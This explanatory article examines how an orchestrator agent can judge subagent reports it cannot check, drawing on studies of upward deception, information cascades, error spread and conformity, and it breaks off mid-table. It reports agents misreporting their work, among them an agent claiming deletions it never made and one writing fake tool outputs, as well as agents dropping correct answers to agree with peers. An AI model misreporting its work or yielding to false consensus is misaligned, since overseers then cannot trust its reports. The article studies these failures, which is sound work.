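# How orchestrator agents should weigh claims from subagents they cannot directly check

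## What does an orchestrator know about the work its subagents report?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as web search, a file system or a command line, that let it act as well as answer. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation to an agent as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that this authority extends to choosing the method and deciding how to describe the result.

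At any moment, a model can draw only on its training and its context window. The context window is a limited stretch of text that holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several model instances that run with separate conversation contexts, with code coordinating them (Anthropic, 2026). In the systems discussed here, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns subtasks, reads the reports that come back and decides what the system concludes or does. A subagent works on one assigned subtask, usually in its own context, and reports back. The harness is the software that runs the models, passes messages between them and sets their permissions. When Anthropic built a research product this way, it found that the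 design works best for tasks that split into many parallel parts, overflow a single context window or need many complicated tools.

The separate contexts also create the difficulty, because the orchestrator decides which claims the system accepts but sees only a few paragraphs about most of the work.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a payment service has charged some customers twice, and an engineer asks an orchestrator to find the cause and fix it. The orchestrator sends out three subagents. One examines the retry code, which resends a charge when the card processor does not answer in time. Another examines the database, and the third examines the notifications that the processor sends back. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide recommends this kind of use, in which subagents investigate possible causes of a failure in parallel.

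Each delegation begins with a message that the orchestrator writes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context, according to the documentation that Anthropic publishes. It gets standing instructions of its own, the task message and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not get the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has already read. If the engineer mentioned an hour ago that the double charges began after a database upgrade, the subagent lacks that fact unless the orchestrator put it in the message. (Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork, too, hands back only its final result.)

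The subagent might then open forty files, search the logs, run some tests and give up on two ideas. At the end it reports that the retry code causes the duplicate charges, because it resends a charge after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt went through. The orchestrator combines this with the other two reports into one account. It then tells the engineer that the retry code is at fault, or changes the code itself.

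By design, most of what a subagent sees never reaches the orchestrator. Anthropic recommends subagents for jobs with bulky output because only a summary returns. The software engineer Rahul Garg goes further in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), arguing that keeping material out of the orchestrator's context is the main reason to have subagents, and that they should never return failed approaches, repeated file reads or noisy intermediate reasoning.

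This is sensible advice for keeping a context tidy, but failed approaches are what a sceptical reader would most want to see. The orchestrator cannot tell from the report whether the subagent found even one double charge that a retry had produced, or only code that could produce one. It also cannot tell how many of the duplicates the subagent examined, whether it tried to reproduce the fault, or whether it looked for duplicates with no retry near them.

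Reports lose more detail when they pass through more agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that after several handoffs through an orchestrator, critical details are "often lost or summarized away". By default, Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, down to three layers, so the sentence about the retry code may be the result of three successive summaries.

### Why the orchestrator cannot simply look

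The obvious reply is that the orchestrator should check. There are four different reasons why it may be unable to.

An orchestrator may lack the tools to check a subagent's report. Claude Code lets a developer connect a tool server to one subagent and keep it out of the main conversation. If only the retry subagent can query the card processor's logs, the orchestrator cannot repeat the query. This obstacle depends on configuration, and it doesn't arise in OpenAI's system, where every agent in the tree has the same tools.

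The orchestrator may lack the ability to check a subagent's claim. It could have the retry code and still be unable to judge whether two requests can overlap in the way the subagent describes. Developers can run a subagent on a different model from the orchestrator's, and if that model is stronger or specialized, the orchestrator may be unable to follow its reasoning. Often the subagent is the weaker of the two, since Anthropic also suggests giving subtasks to faster and cheaper models.

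More often, probably, the orchestrator has the tools and skill to check its subagents' claims but lacks the budget, because checking everything would take about as much work as doing the tasks itself. Garg describes a session in which the orchestrator proposed a quick look at its running subagents. Twice, the tool it used pulled in a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, which then stayed in the orchestrator's context on every later turn. Garg had no exact accounting of the costs, and the orchestrator itself judged this to be the session's worst expense. With a limited budget, the orchestrator can check only some claims and has to choose which.

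Sometimes the orchestrator can't observe what a subagent reports because the event is over. The subagent may have seen a queue of stuck payments that has since emptied, or an error that appeared once under heavy load. Only a record made at the time can help the orchestrator check the report, and such records expire. Claude Code, for example, deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default. Until then, the orchestrator can resume the subagent with its full history and question it, but the answers still come from the same source as the original report.

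Identifying what prevents a check helps because the remedies differ. A new permission solves a lack of access, and a more capable checker solves a lack of ability. But if the claim is about a past state, such as that of a server at two in the afternoon, no additional resources can bring that state back.

### Four ways for the same report to go wrong

Suppose the claim about the retry code is unfounded, meaning that the subagent reported it as fact although its evidence does not support it. The claim might still be true. The subagent could have come to make it in quite different ways.

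- The subagent made an honest mistake. It matched the double charges against the log of retries, found that they coincided, and overlooked that the two logs use different time zones.
- It drew an unsupported inference. It read the code, saw that a retry could charge a customer twice, and reported that retries do. Everything it read was real, but it had no evidence for the step from "can" to "does".
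- It falsely reported completed work. It added that it had reproduced the fault in a test environment, when the test environment never started.
- It told a deliberate falsehood. It had found double charges with no retry involved, and left them out so that its answer would pass as finished.

Researchers have mostly measured the last two, and they do not draw the line between them in the same place. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put the gap between work and report into a formula. Let *g* be the goal, *τ* the full history of what the agent did and observed, and *R* its final report. Let Φ be a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Upward deception" then occurs when

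Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

that is, when the task looks successful from the report and counts as a failure on the full history. The person who receives the report has only *R*.

The formula doesn't refer to intent, so taken alone it would also apply to an agent that sincerely believed it had succeeded. The experiments are narrower because they give the agent an obstacle, such as a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues disabled the tool for reading a file, GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models on that task. Kimi-k2 did so in 97.5%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can do much better.

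*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them recent, on 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications. Each task included a source of pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. An automated auditor compared what the agent told the user with a time-ordered record of what the agent had done and seen. The auditor did not count honest failures or disclosed limitations against the agent, and it did not try to establish a motive. The rate of misleading reports was zero for Claude Opus 5, 1.73% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

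In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote apparent tool outputs and return numbers into its response for a return that never went through. An orchestrator should therefore be cautious even when a report includes convincing detail, because the subagent that made the claim also wrote the detail.

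*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to use those percentages as a guide to which models an orchestrator can trust. Its agents were given the relevant facts, so false statements could not be explained by ignorance, and each of its 1,532 tasks was run in a neutral version and in a version with some inducement to deceive. On long multi-step tasks, Claude Opus 5, which had a clean record in Zhang and colleagues' study, behaved deceptively in 58.29% of the neutral versions and 83.33% of those with an inducement. On tool-use tasks, the figures were 9.27% and 36.04%.

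The two teams used different tasks, definitions and judge models, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to the gap between their results. Xu and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 100 sampled cases and found 97% agreement, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A model does not have a single rate of false reporting that holds across tasks.

*DecepEval* includes an inducement that Xu and colleagues call opportunity, meaning limited observability and weak verification. An orchestrator usually works under roughly these conditions with its subagents. However, the overall increases in the paper pool opportunity with pressure, incentives and conflicting goals, so they do not isolate the effect of opportunity. In all three sets of experiments, the agent was also reporting to a user. An orchestrator is in much the same position as that user, but applying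 the results to it assumes that agents report to other agents as they do to people.

The four histories matter because different checks expose them. Asking the subagent for its grounds may quickly expose an unsupported inference. That question can miss a false report of completed work, but comparing the report with the harness's own record of tool calls will expose it. Both checks can miss an honest mistake, because the subagent did the work and gives its reasons sincerely, so someone has to look at the logs again and notice the time zones. To detect a deliberate falsehood, the orchestrator needs evidence that the subagent neither wrote nor selected.

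Humans who delegate to agents are in no better position to know about the work. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and found that the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

### Whom to obey and what to believe

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. When Claude orchestrates subagents that are also Claude, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat their reports as "conversational inputs rather than as instructions from a principal". A subagent's report therefore has the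 same status as a search result or a shared document, and any instruction inside it is information for the orchestrator to consider.

Claude Code's harness supports the rule by delivering a subagent's report under a header stating that instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings, and marks what it finds. The scan doesn't check whether the report's claims are true, so it would not flag a false diagnosis of the payment fault.

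Suppose the retry subagent ends its report with an instruction to switch off retries on the live service at once. Under the rule, the orchestrator doesn't have to obey. But the engineer asked for a fix, so if the orchestrator believes the false claim that retries cause the double charges, it has its own reason to switch them off. If it does, the double charges will continue, and customers whose payments fail for ordinary reasons will no longer get a second attempt. Later steps may also rely on the same false claim.

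Askell and colleagues ask Claude to use good judgement about what to believe, and give two examples. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. A subagent's report could be as reliable as either, since it may pass on a test result exactly, repeat something from a poor website, or offer a guess, all in the same even tone. The orchestrator therefore has no method for deciding how much a claim about retry code should count. This is not an oversight, because the constitution generally favours judgement over fixed rules, and Askell and colleagues expect to publish more guidance on settings with several agents.

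Five schemes offer such a method:

- Voting: put the question to several subagents and take the answer that most of them give.
- Confidence weighting: give each answer more or less weight according to the subagent's stated or estimated reliability.
- Debate: have the subagents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.
- Independent re-derivation: have another agent work out the cause from the code and logs without relying on the first agent's answer.
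- Provenance records: store with each claim where it came from, what supports it, whether anyone checked it and what depends on it.

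## How does one unfounded claim become the belief of the whole system?

Two economics papers from 1992 showed how sensible people can settle on a wrong answer even when almost all of them have evidence against it. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagines two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and a hundred people who arrive one at a time. Everyone starts with a slight preference for A and has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and ninety-nine of them favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels their own tip for B, so they follow their slight preference and choose A too. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and reasons as the second did. Everyone after them does the same, and all hundred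 people eat at A.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. It begins when a person's best choice is to copy earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests.

This can happen very early. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, one of which is right. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. The first person follows their signal. The second does too, unless it conflicts with the first choice, in which case they toss a coin. Suppose the first two chose the same option and the third person has a signal against it. That signal cancels the first person's. The second choice is still some evidence for the option, because it had an 85% chance of happening if the option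 is right and a 65% chance if it is wrong. The odds that the first two are right are 85 to 65, or about 57%, so the third person should copy them.

The fourth person is in the same position, because the third choice revealed nothing about the third signal. The group then gains no more information, however many people join. With these signals, the group settles on the wrong option about one time in four. If 101 such people had each voted on their own signal alone, the majority would almost never have been wrong. But because a cascade depends on the signals of very few people, a little new public evidence can overturn it.

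### Agents that build on one another's text

Suppose the orchestrator accepts the report that the retry code causes the double charges. It includes the diagnosis in its next three task messages, which ask one subagent for a fix, another for an automated test and another for a notice to customers. All three subagents name retries as the cause in their work, although none of them looked at a double charge. This is an error cascade, in which one agent's error spreads to others that take its output as a premise. Once the orchestrator treats the diagnosis as settled and later steps rely on it, it has become a system-level belief.

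The people in the economists' models have private evidence and a good reason to set it aside. The subagent that writes the fix has no evidence of its own, because nobody asked it to examine the cause. It starts from the diagnosis, so the claim can spread without any agent weighing it against evidence.

The people in the queue also know that a copied choice adds little evidence. In the example with 70% signals, the thousandth person has no more reason for confidence than the third. An orchestrator that mistook the three documents for three independent confirmations would grow more confident with each one, and could end up nearly certain based on a single reading of the code.

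One advantage of text over a bare choice is that it can include supporting evidence. If the retry subagent attaches the log entries for the duplicate charges, the orchestrator can look at them, and the cascade may never start. Much of this advantage is lost when the orchestrator receives only a summary.

There is also a difference in timing. Each person in the queue chooses once, whereas agents may exchange messages for many rounds. A claim can then come back to the subagent that first made it, with apparent support from the others. (Agents also sometimes give up a correct answer of their own because other agents disagree. That is conformity, and it can happen even when an agent has good evidence.)

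### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of spread with a model similar to those used for infectious disease. The model follows a single false claim through a group of agents. The claim may contradict the facts, or the agent's evidence may not support it, and this second case is close to what makes a claim unfounded.

An agent has adopted the claim if its output states, implies or depends on the claim. For example, a subagent that rewrites the retry code to stop double charges has adopted the diagnosis that the retry code causes them, even if it never mentions that diagnosis. Quoting the diagnosis in order to reject it does not count as adopting it.

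Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*. In the next round,

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) *fᵢ*(*t*).

The decay δ is the probability that an agent which holds the claim drops it during a round, because it corrects itself, forgets the claim or meets outside evidence. The first term therefore covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that did not hold it and now take it up, with probability

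*fᵢ*(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *sⱼ*(*t*)),

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The transmission β is the probability that one source which holds the claim passes it on in a round. Each source gets a separate chance, and the agent escapes only if all of them fail. If β is 0.3, a single source converts an agent with probability 0.3, and three sources do so with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

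The formula describes what agents do and would be a poor rule for what they should believe. Three subagents that copied the diagnosis from the same report supply no more evidence than one, but in the formula they more than double the chance of adoption.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a claim to spread when few agents hold it. At that stage the number of adopters changes each round by a factor of roughly

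(1 − δ) + βρ,

so the claim spreads if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom. It measures how strongly the pattern of connections multiplies a small signal from one round to the next.

If an orchestrator exchanges messages with four subagents that do not message one another, ρ is 2. A claim that starts with the orchestrator can go out to any of the four and come back, so there are four possible round trips. Each takes two rounds, which gives a factor of two per round. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, the growth factor is 0.8 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.4, so the expected number of adopters grows by about 40% a round at first.

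With the same decay, the claim would die out on average if β were below 0.1. If instead all five agents read one another's output, ρ would rise to 4 and the number of adopters would double each round.

Growth slows as fewer agents have yet to adopt the claim. With these values, the full equations settle at a 71% probability that the orchestrator holds the claim and a 52% probability that each subagent does. These levels are the same whether the claim began with the orchestrator or a subagent, although it spreads faster from the orchestrator.

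The growth condition can mislead if messages travel only one way. In a chain where each agent hands its work to the next and nothing comes back, ρ is zero, so the condition never holds, but a claim can still reach every agent. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for such a chain. At that rate, a claim survives three handovers about 78% of the time, even if it gets only one chance at each. Reports that pass up through three layers of subagents form the same kind of chain, so an error can reach the orchestrator without a feedback loop.

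Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each pattern of connections. The model fitted the results closely, with β between 0.37 and 0.92 and almost no decay, but it had two adjustable numbers and only four rounds to predict for each pattern. The codeword also meant nothing, so no agent had a reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore shows how readily agents copy text, but not how readily they believe a diagnosis.

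The model fit runs with meaningful false claims less closely. In one analysis δ was at most 0.02 for all six frameworks tested, but another gave 0.08 and 0.10 for two of the same frameworks. These values seem to describe particular set-ups, and Xie and colleagues call the growth condition a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. The condition is most useful for showing what a designer can change. Fewer connections lower ρ, and screening claims before agents reuse them, which Xie and colleagues also tried, lowers β.

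### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in working systems by planting a false notice in six frameworks (software kits for building multi-agent systems). The notice, about a move to a new data source, was plausible but out of date. Each team had three or four agents, and the teams included reviewers.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. The notice spread step by step along chains, and it spread to all the workers at once when a central agent adopted it. Where the agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three steps. The reviewers did not reliably stop it, perhaps because they had received the same notice as the other agents.

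These numbers are alarming, but Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions. Developers write these instructions, and models follow them more readily than they follow a report, so the first agent was almost certain to adopt the notice. The tests show what happens after one agent has accepted an error, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an orchestrator would accept one from a subagent.

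Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to that situation. Xie and colleagues introduced the false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it ended up in the team's final product. It almost never did. The clear exception was the MetaGPT framework on multi-step mathematics problems, where the claim got through in 46.7% of runs. More persuasive versions of the claims got through in most runs on five of the six frameworks, so presentation matters a great deal. A subagent's report is probably somewhere between the ordinary and the more persuasive claims. Nobody designed it to mislead, but it is fluent and confident, and it answers exactly the question the orchestrator asked.

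How widely an error spreads also depends on where it starts. LangGraph and CrewAI both arrange agents around a central supervisor or manager, which acts as the orchestrator. Adoption reached 100% in both when the notice started with that central agent, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker.

These teams had four members, so a worker that always adopted the notice would have made up 25% of the team by itself. The lower figures suggest that the worker often ignored the notice or never had a chance to use it. In LangGraph, for instance, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it. The central agent may also have filtered out some of the workers' errors, which would mean that the model is wrong to use a single β for every connection.

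Even so, the 100% figures show why the orchestrator's decision about a report matters. While a diagnosis is only in one subagent's report, the orchestrator may be the only agent that sees it. If the orchestrator accepts the diagnosis, every later task message will include it, and the other subagents will receive it from the agent whose instructions they are supposed to follow.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time, an effect they call consensus inertia. They corrected the error at the second, fourth or sixth step of a run and counted "polluted rounds", meaning the amount of erroneous material that the agents had produced by then. The counts were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. The increase alone doesn't show inertia, because a later correction leaves more time to produce such material, so the count would rise even if agents accepted every correction at once.

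The argument is still plausible for work that builds on itself. Suppose the orchestrator has changed the retry code, added a test and told customers what went wrong, and then someone checks the payment logs and finds evidence that conflicts with all three. Correcting the diagnosis does not undo any of them, and an orchestrator might also treat the test and the notice as reasons to doubt the new evidence. A cascade is easy to break in the economists' models because everyone knows how little evidence it rests on, but agents that have lost track of where a claim came from don't know this.

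### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on this question. It compared a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents, across six sets of tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. The study tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in 2025 or earlier, and gave the competing designs the same tools and matched computing budgets.

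Agents working independently reportedly amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The success rates show that this does not mean independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

| Design | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
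| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between subagents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the average success rates. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues call this ratio task-level amplification and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

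The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures. They estimate it from the tokens in the agents' execution traces, which record what each agent wrote and did. The figures therefore measure wasted effort, not how many agents came to believe a false claim.

In the independent design, agents never read one another's output, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. An error can reach the final answer, but no agent can pick it up from another, so the figure of 17.2 cannot be a rate of spread in the sense that Xie and colleagues use.

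The figure is also hard to reconcile with the amount of work the agents did. Independent agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, the smallest increase among the four designs, yet they had by far the highest factor for extra work. The factor was not a significant predictor of success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems. It is better to leave it out of any estimate of how often an orchestrator will be wrong.

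The same study's breakdown of errors is more useful. An orchestrator that compares reports before combining them seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents left out an established fact they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator and 24.1% for independent agents. Logical contradictions fell from 12.3%–18.7% for single agents to 9.1% with an orchestrator.

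Catching these mistakes did not make orchestrated systems more successful overall. They did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which can be split into separate questions, and 50.3% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Part of the problem was that messages between agents used up budget that a single agent could use for the task.

The kinds of error that became less common are also ones that an orchestrator can notice by comparing reports. The retry diagnosis might pass such a comparison. If the database subagent found nothing unusual and the notifications subagent reported only a few delays, neither report would contradict the claim that retries are to blame, and both might seem to support it by ruling out other causes.

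### When errors shrink along the way

Passing text through more agents can also remove errors, since a later agent may notice and correct a mistake. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each model after the first received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a revised answer. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false content. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

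Because of the design, it is unclear how much of this fall was due to correction. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the three-agent chains. The score may therefore have fallen partly because LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims on these topics.

A separate test that varied the order of the models allows a fairer comparison. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, against about 0.418 when it answered first, which suggests a real but smaller improvement. But factual accuracy in the main three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Models later in the chain deleted some claims, and a vaguer answer can contain fewer errors but give the reader less information.

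Jamshidi and colleagues model the average error with an equation. Apart from random variation, each agent's error score is a fraction α of the previous agent's score plus a fresh contribution from the difficulty of the question. If α is below 1, old errors fade, but fresh errors keep the score from falling below a floor. With α at 0.5 and a fresh contribution of 0.1, the score settles at 0.2 however long the chain is.

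This is compatible with the spread of a single claim, because the two models track different things, and the average error can fall while a particular error persists. When Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims from one answer to the next, they found that later agents corrected 35.2% and weakened 19.4%. Another 21.3% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7.3% became worse. Before the orchestrator switches off retries, it needs to know whether the diagnosis is one of the errors that survived, which it can't tell from a lower average.

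Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied six agents that exchanged answers to factual questions for five rounds. In ordinary runs, the amount of false content ended at 0.94 times its starting level. Making some of the agents assert false claims increased it, and corrupting the verifier that judged which claims were sound increased it most, by a factor of 1.45.

The numbers are too unreliable to use as rates. For the same ordinary runs without any defence, different parts of the paper give 1.8% and 0.6% false content, and growth factors of 0.94 and 1.00. But the conditions rank in the same order in both sets of results, and there is a plausible explanation for that order. When a verifier wrongly approves a claim, agents that would otherwise have questioned it have a reason to accept it.

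## Why do agents give up correct answers to agree with one another?

An agent in an error cascade often has no answer of its own to abandon, because nobody asked it for one. Suppose instead that the orchestrator asks all three subagents what causes the double charges, then shows each the others' answers. The database subagent correctly finds that the upgrade put some payments in the queue twice, but changes its answer after reading that the other two blame the retry code.

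The database subagent might have changed its answer for any of three reasons. The other reports might contain a good argument, such as a log entry that seems to rule out the queue. The subagent might treat the two votes as evidence in themselves. Or its training might have left it with a tendency to agree, whatever the evidence. The term "conformity" covers the second and third reasons, while "inter-agent sycophancy" covers only the third.

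It can be sensible for an agent to treat other agents' votes as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the database subagent is right 80% of the time, and two other subagents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that the database subagent is wrong and both others are right is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.098. The chance that it is right and both others are wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.072. So when both others disagree with it, switching is the better choice and is right 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the database subagent gives up a correct answer, so a count of abandoned correct answers doesn't by itself show that agents are sycophantic.

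### How experiments separate the causes

Researchers can rule out good arguments as the cause by showing an agent only the others' answers, without their reasons. It is harder to tell whether the agent treats those answers as evidence or simply prefers to agree, because both lead to the same change.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, studied this with a question that has no right answer. Six models voted on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. The researchers gave each model a private preference and told it that some colleagues favoured the other fruit. In one version the ballot was secret, and in another everyone would see how the model had voted. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both, so any extra agreement in the open ballot can't come from treating those opinions as evidence.

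Four of the six models agreed more often in the open ballot. GPT-5.1 barely responded to that change, but agreed much more often when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models also agreed more when the colleagues had seen the room and its lighting, which gave the models a reason to treat the colleagues' opinions as evidence.

This shows that a social cue can change a model's vote without adding information. It is weaker evidence about how models vote on questions of fact, because a model loses nothing by giving way in a vote about fruit, and the models may just have written what a polite employee would do.

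### What BenchForm measured

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They tested 11 models under five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six other agents give the right answer first.
- Wrong Guidance: six other agents give the same wrong answer first.
- Trust: the six agents are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
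- Doubt: the six agents are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly under the protocol. Across the largest models from five families, it averaged 23.5% for Wrong Guidance, 31.3% for Trust and 47.2% for Doubt.

The name is misleading for Doubt, where the peers are right and the model errs by rejecting their answer. The increase from Wrong Guidance to Trust is expected if an agent takes a good track record as evidence. The rate also includes any mistakes the model would have made on a second attempt without peers.

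Individual models differed enormously. Under Wrong Guidance, the rate was 95.3% for Qwen2-7B and 9.2% for Llama3.1-70B.

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies and measured the share of a model's correct answers that it kept under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. With a system prompt that encouraged independent thinking, Llama3-70B's share rose from 28.6% to 40.0% and Qwen2-72B's from 57.6% to 68.6%. Asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama3-70B's share even more, to 68.5%. But the same request made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow wrong peers in the Trust protocol, where its conformity rate rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

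They also asked models that had conformed to explain their answers. Llama3-70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. An orchestrator therefore can't rely on a subagent to report that it changed its answer to match the others.

### Group labels and a lone ally

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, counted conformity more strictly. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nine tasks ranging from science questions to logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh context, along with the answers of seven scripted participants, who had all chosen the same wrong option without giving reasons. They counted the model as conforming only if it switched to that option.

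The models switched in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels placed the majority in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they placed it in another group. These are averages over three kinds of group, which were AI or human, model family, and arbitrary color names. The arbitrary names produced the largest drop, to 4.2% when the model was in "Group Blue" and the majority in "Group Green".

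A group's colour is unrelated to how likely its members are to be right, so the models were not simply weighing votes as evidence. A general preference for agreement doesn't explain the result either, since the models agreed less with Group Green than with participants who had no label.

Reasoning before answering cut the baseline from 13.3% to 6.7% and made most of the group effects too small to distinguish from chance. Models also conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest. That fits the evidence explanation, because an agent whose answer is less reliable has more reason to defer.

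The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people in the 1950s which of three lines matched another in length. In the critical trials, actors in the room had already given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one actor gave the right answer. The majority was still large, so people seem to have conformed less because it was no longer unanimous.

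A single ally did not help the models in this way. When one of the seven participants gave the right answer and there were no group labels, the average conformity rate was 14.1%, about the same as the original 13.3%. Five of the 12 models conformed more often with an ally than without one, while the four largest conformed slightly less. Most smaller models kept following the wrong answer until the right one had nearly as many supporters. They seem to have been counting votes, in which case one ally would make little difference because six to one is almost as lopsided as seven to nothing.

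When the participants had group labels, an ally could even increase conformity, which rose to 21.4% if the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not. Adding one dissenting subagent to a discussion may therefore protect the others much less than Asch's results suggest.

### Is training on human approval to blame?

Developers often train chat models by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that this preference data favours answers that agree with the user, so a model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong. The model could plausibly defer to other agents in the same way, because harnesses often put their answers in the same message as the user's question.

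Soffer and colleagues doubt that this explains conformity between agents. Human raters rewarded models for pleasing the raters themselves, not a third party in the conversation. A habit of pleasing people should also make models follow human majorities most closely, but the largest increase in conformity came from a majority of AI peers. The researchers suspect that the models picked up group loyalty from the human writing in their training data.

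Their experiment can't settle the question because all 12 models had been through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on human preferences. This training remains a plausible cause of a general tendency to agree, but it does not explain the effect of the colour labels.

### When agents answer back

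Unlike scripted participants, which never reconsider, the agents in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds of debate. The paper defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned role. A debater's role is to defend an accurate answer when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the arguments on their merits.

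To measure the damage, they sort each group of answers into four states. In positive agreement (PA) all agents are right, and in negative agreement (NA) they all give the same wrong answer. In positive disagreement (PD) the answers differ and at least one is right, while in negative disagreement (ND) they differ and all are wrong. The disagreement collapse rate is then

DCR = |(NA_final ∪ ND_final ∪ PD_final) ∩ PD₀| / |PD₀|,

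where PD₀ is the set of questions that begin in positive disagreement. If there are 100 such questions and every agent ends up right on 40 of them, the rate is 60%.

If agents still disagree at the end, the formula counts this as a collapse. That is too harsh for an orchestrator's purposes, because two conflicting diagnoses at least show that there is something to check.

Yao and colleagues used two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. These are their results on a test of common-sense questions, with and without a judge that picks one of the debaters' answers:

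| Debaters | Best single agent | Accuracy without judge | DCR without judge | Accuracy with judge | DCR with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
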